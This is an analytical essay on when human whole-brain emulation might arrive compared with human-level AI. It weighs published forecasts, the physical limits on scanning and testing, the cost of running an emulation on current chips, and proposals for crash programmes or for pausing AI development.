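Even after emulating a mouse brain, researchers would still have to emulate a human brain, which is far larger. Forecasts of when they might do so range from the 2040s to 2125, and most leave out any help from AI much better than today's.

### Forecasts with different finishing lines

The median date of 2064 comes from *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014), which simulated 100,000 possible futures. Each simulation drew random values for the level of detail an emulation needs, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, the future price of computing, and the time that scanning and neuroscience would take. Emulation arrived once the computing, scanning and neuroscience were all ready. In 20% of the futures, computers never became powerful enough. Among the futures in which emulation arrived, half had it by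 2064, a quarter by 2053 and only 2.4% before 2040.

The result depends heavily on guesses about computers, which were the last technology to arrive in 56% of the futures. The median moved to 2059 with an older set of price data and to 2115 with a plain exponential curve. Sandberg warned that the model mostly combines his own guesses. The model also includes no speed-up from advanced AI, so it is best read as a forecast for a world in which AI changes research very little.

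Neuroscientists are more cautious, partly because their survey used a stricter standard. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 of them about emulations whose behaviour nobody could distinguish from the original's. The median estimates were a 50% chance of emulating a worm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125, with a 10% chance for a human by 2075. The human figure is approximate because only about 8% of the people invited took part and the survey offered no dates between 2095 and 2125.

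Schons sets an easier target, a generic human emulation that doesn't preserve any particular person's memories or personality. If researchers first succeed with a fly or a fish, he thinks they could emulate a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. But he acknowledges that the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer.

In a 2026 memo on emulation and AI safety, an analyst puts the earliest date for emulation in the mid-2040s, if nobody builds human-level AI first. The memo relies on Schons's forecast, so it doesn't independently confirm it. The analyst adds that such forecasts generally mean simulating a brain for a few seconds. A copy with fixed connections might manage that, but not much more. Schons's requirements include changing connections, but much of his essay rests on a report by Zanichelli and colleagues, who say the report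 gives only a glimpse of how brains change.

A very loose standard for brain emulation would be easy to meet. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons for about five minutes of brain time. Schons points out that they had to guess most of the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 experts, whose median estimates were a 20% chance that any computer system capable of subjective experience would exist by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. A brain emulation might qualify, but the experts expected machine learning to produce the first such system, so their dates are of little use for predicting emulation.

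| Forecast | What has to exist | Date | What it assumes about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | A running human emulation | Median 2064, if ever | No speed-up |
| Schons | A generic human emulation | Late 2040s, or 20–50 years later | Large help with some steps |
| 2026 memo | A human emulation, perhaps for seconds | Mid-2040s at the earliest | No human-level AI |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | A copy that behaves just like the original | Median 2125 | Nothing specified |
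| Caviola and Saad | Any computer system with subjective experience | 50% by 2050 | AI probably gets there first |

Even fairly cautious forecasts put human-level AI no later than the most optimistic of these dates for emulation. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and computing trends, and a median of 2047 from the latest large survey of AI researchers.

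### Fast work and slow work

If human-level AI comes first, it could do much of the remaining research on emulation. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 discussion between the researcher David Dalrymple (known online as davidad), Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and others, ranks the tasks by how soon AI could speed them up. Tracing neurons is first, because AI has been doing it since about 2017. It is followed by turning a wiring map into a working model, getting more information out of each image, and designing microscopes and slicing machines. The hardest task to automate is running the factories that would build and repair the microscopes.

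Other work takes time however clever the researchers are. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before researchers can test how they change. To scan a human brain by expansion microscopy, technicians would cut it into about 1.2 million one-cubic-millimetre blocks, and each block would spend four or five days soaking, swelling and waiting to be imaged. Studying how a mouse's memories change over six months takes six months. More equipment would let researchers do more of this work at once, but it wouldn't shorten any single step.

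A simple formula gives the effect on the total:

time = F/s + P

Here F is the number of years of work that AI can speed up, s is how many times faster AI makes it, and P is the number of years of physical work. Suppose emulation would take 20 years without this speedup, with F = 14 and P = 6. The last two columns of the table show what would happen if extra equipment and better planning also shortened the physical work.

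| Speed-up from AI | Physical work takes 6 years | Physical work takes 3 years | Physical work takes 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | 17 years | 15 years |
| 10 times | 7.4 years | 4.4 years | 2.4 years |
| 100 times | 6.1 years | 3.1 years | 1.1 years |
| Unlimited | 6 years | 3 years | 1 year |

If the project includes six years of physical work, even infinitely fast AI makes it only about three times as fast. Once AI has sped up its share of the work tenfold, speeding that share up another tenfold saves little more than a year, while halving the time spent on physical work saves three years.

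Schons expects the physical work to remain a serious limit. The process has dozens of interdependent steps, and people learn many of them only through years of laboratory practice. But AI could reduce the physical work by choosing better experiments, and Schons doesn't say by how much.

### Why the wait could be years

The 2026 memo includes a schedule for a world in which superintelligent AI arrives tomorrow and money is plentiful.

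| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Learning how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months |
| Scanning, copying and testing a mouse | 2–4 months |
| Preparing and scanning a human brain | 2–4 months |

These steps mostly have to happen in order, so together they take 7 to 20 months. But the analyst expects a wait of several years, since something could go wrong at every stage and a careful project might copy a monkey before a person. Scanning also destroys the brain, so if researchers later found that they had failed to record an important protein, they could not scan the same brain again.

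The analyst worries most about the step of learning how connections between neurons change over hours and days. Sleep, hormones, drugs and small genetic differences all affect this process. A copy with slightly wrong rules might seem normal at first, then drift away from the original, as a person might change on long-term medication. To find the right rules, researchers would grow neurons, stimulate them, and then destroy them to see what had changed. Nobody knows how many measurements this would take, but the memo estimates that a million would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion.

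Parts of the schedule look too short. It allows for only one or two rounds of testing on mice. If each round had a one-in-five chance of producing a copy that worked, researchers would need five rounds on average, which would take 15 months at three months a round.

The equipment could cause delays too. By the memo's figures, scanning a human brain in one year would take 16,000 microscopes. Scanning it in four months would take 48,000, and in two months, 96,000. Manufacturers currently make a few hundred comparable instruments a year. The figure of 16,000 assumes that engineers can combine the best expansion method with much faster optics. A one-year scan would take about 900,000 of the microscopes that researchers have used for that method so far.

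A superintelligent AI might invent a faster way to scan brains. The analyst doubts it, because any scanner has to resolve details about 15 nanometres across and collect petabytes of data, but admits not having looked very hard for alternatives.

If human-level AI arrived in 2028 and emulation took another two to five years, the first human emulation would come between 2030 and 2033, long before Schons's date. Somebody would have to spend about $10 billion to copy a brain when AI could already do a person's work.

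### The cost of running a copy

According to the memo, one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, introduced in 2022, or the equivalent. The main limit is memory. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and storing their current state at roughly 20 bytes each takes 3.4 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so this would take about 42,000 chips. The lower estimates assume that programmers can leave out many of the weakest synapses, an assumption nobody has tested in a detailed brain simulation.

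At $2 per chip per hour, an emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The analyst's central figure is $40,000, compared with about $200 an hour for a senior professional. The same chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. The world's entire stock of AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations if it did nothing else.

The analyst expects a top speed of about five times human speed. The simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and every chip has to finish one step before any can start the next. At five times human speed, the chips have 20 microseconds for each step. Updating the neurons takes about 11 microseconds, which leaves about nine for exchanging signals. At ten times human speed, each step would have to finish in ten microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons. On this hardware, Salamon's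 emulated researchers could not think a thousand times faster than people.

Even five times human speed may be optimistic. The Fudan simulation used 14,000 chips and ran at 1/120 of human speed, although it had only a fifth to a tenth of the real number of synapses per neuron. It would have to run 600 times as fast to reach five times human speed. Most of the improvement in the memo comes from updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it, but published tests of that technique have used single chips, not thousands that have to exchange signals.

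The cost estimate is more likely to be too high, because it uses present-day prices for a technology that may be decades away. If computing per dollar grew 1.5-fold a year, the hourly cost would fall from $40,000 to about $12 in 20 years. At 1.2-fold a year, it would fall to about $1,000. Emulations that arrived in the 2040s might be cheaper than human workers, but ones that arrived in 2030 would still cost around $8,000 an hour, even at the faster rate. Cheaper chips would also make AI cheaper, so they wouldn't help emulations compete with it.

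Computing was the most likely cause of delay in Sandberg's model, but these figures also suggest that it no longer is. At $40,000 an hour, his largest budget of $1 billion would pay for nearly three years of one emulation's time.

### Insurance against stalled AI

All this assumes that AI keeps improving. Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, argues for working on emulation in case it doesn't. He starts from an essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted more than ten tenfold increases in effective computing power during the 2020s. Much of that growth comes from gains that companies can make only once, such as designing specialised chips and raising spending from millions of dollars to hundreds of billions. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by the time a computing cluster costs $100 billion to $1 trillion, progress may slow sharply.

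Koene thinks AI developers would then need new ideas, which might have to come from the brain. He favours copying whole brains over studying single regions because intelligence may depend on how the regions' different methods work together. A detailed copy would let researchers follow one thought from beginning to end and see what caused what.

Koene wrote that people would know within a few years whether AI was stalling. Two and a half years later there is no sign of a stall, and the recent speed-up suggests the opposite. Emulation research can still be worth funding as insurance against an unlikely stall. The 2026 memo unintentionally supports Koene on timing, since it argues that so small a field could not absorb a billion dollars quickly. If AI did stall in the early 2030s, researchers who had started training people in the 2020s would have a useful lead. However, Koene mainly hopes to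 get ideas for AI from the brain, so the research might lead to brain-inspired AI instead of emulation.

### Crash programmes

Other researchers want to speed up emulation because they expect AI to arrive soon. About thirty of them met near Oxford in May 2023. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the report of that meeting, lists three conditions for the strategy to work: human-level AI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation greatly, and the effort must not create new dangers.

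Robert McIntyre, of the brain-preservation company Nectome, told the workshop that uploading a human brain might be possible within five years. He thought scanning every synapse would take less than a year and cost under $100 million. Schons later estimated that mapping just a mouse brain would cost about as much.

Dalrymple gave a more detailed plan, which he said might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. Technicians would enlarge brain tissue elevenfold in each direction, so that a human brain filled about 1.9 cubic metres. They would then image it with light-sheet microscopes. At present speeds, imaging the whole brain in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes, which would cost $120 billion at $200,000 each.

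Mass production could reduce the price of the microscopes. If the cost of each one fell by 20% every time total production doubled, the last ones would cost about 1.4% as much as the first. The real saving would be smaller, because manufacturers have already been through the early doublings.

In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Dalrymple says the main obstacle to brain emulation is the proteins in neurons' membranes. These proteins turn chemical signals into electrical ones and determine how strongly and quickly a cell responds. He argues that thought is too fast to depend on chemicals drifting far through the brain, so a copy can leave out most of a cell's chemistry, but not these proteins. Dozens of kinds probably matter, and a scan has to record how many of each there are throughout the cell.

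Fluorescent labels can distinguish only four to six kinds of protein at once, or perhaps 20 if technicians wash the tissue and stain it repeatedly. Dalrymple suggested either doing many more rounds of washing or joining several dyes into one molecule that works like a coloured barcode. He put the chance that membrane proteins would block the project at about 70%. He put the chance that glia would block it at about 30%. Glia are the brain's non-neuronal cells, and researchers understand their role less well.

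The plan would become far cheaper if a synapse's size and shape were enough to predict its proteins. Researchers could then image tissue with powerful X-rays from particle accelerators called synchrotrons. X-ray imaging is much faster but can't tell many labels apart. Dalrymple estimated that 300 X-ray beamlines could scan a human brain in ten years for about $3 billion. At the workshop, Logan Collins suggested that a single beamline might do it in about a year. Their estimates of total beamline time differ by a factor of about 3,000, mostly because they disagree about image detail and future improvements. Researchers would still have to label the proteins in samples from every part of the brain first, to find out whether shape is enough.

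One reader objected that Dalrymple's argument about speed applies to reactions that take three seconds, whereas the work people want from an emulation involves thinking for five minutes or more. Thinking for that long may depend on slower changes at synapses. An emulation without them might resemble the patient H.M., who could hold a conversation but could not form lasting new memories.

No crash programme has followed on anything like this scale. The workshop's three winning projects received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

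### What a long pause would change

A long pause in AI development would give emulation its best chance of arriving first. If a pause is equally likely to end in any year, we can use the earlier formula for a steady emulation project racing an AI breakthrough, replacing the breakthrough with the end of the pause. If pauses last ten years on average, a 20-year project has a 14% chance of finishing before the pause ends. Early funding that cut the project to 15 years would raise this to 22%. If AI developed before the pause could cut the project to two years, the chance would be 82%.

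The 2026 memo is much less favourable to early funding. It assumes that the pause begins when AI can already help finish an emulation in 12 months, and that spending $100 million beforehand would save about 0.3 of a month. It calculates that this would raise the chance of finishing in time by at most 0.9 percentage points. The analyst also puts only a 1% chance on the world both agreeing to a pause and having a good use for emulations, and concludes that the money would probably do more good elsewhere. But if governments stopped AI before it could do most of the research, early funding would save years of human work instead of days of AI-assisted work.

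The terms of the pause would matter as much as its length. If it banned only the training of more powerful AI models, neuroscientists could keep using existing AI to trace neurons and fit brain models. A limit on large computing clusters could prevent anyone from running a human emulation. Governments might also restrict emulation research because it could lead to brain-inspired AI.

Some proposals would stop both technologies. The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed were divided on a ban until 2040 on creating computer systems with subjective experience, but leaned slightly in favour. Such a ban would presumably cover human emulations, since the same experts rated brain simulations as the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience.
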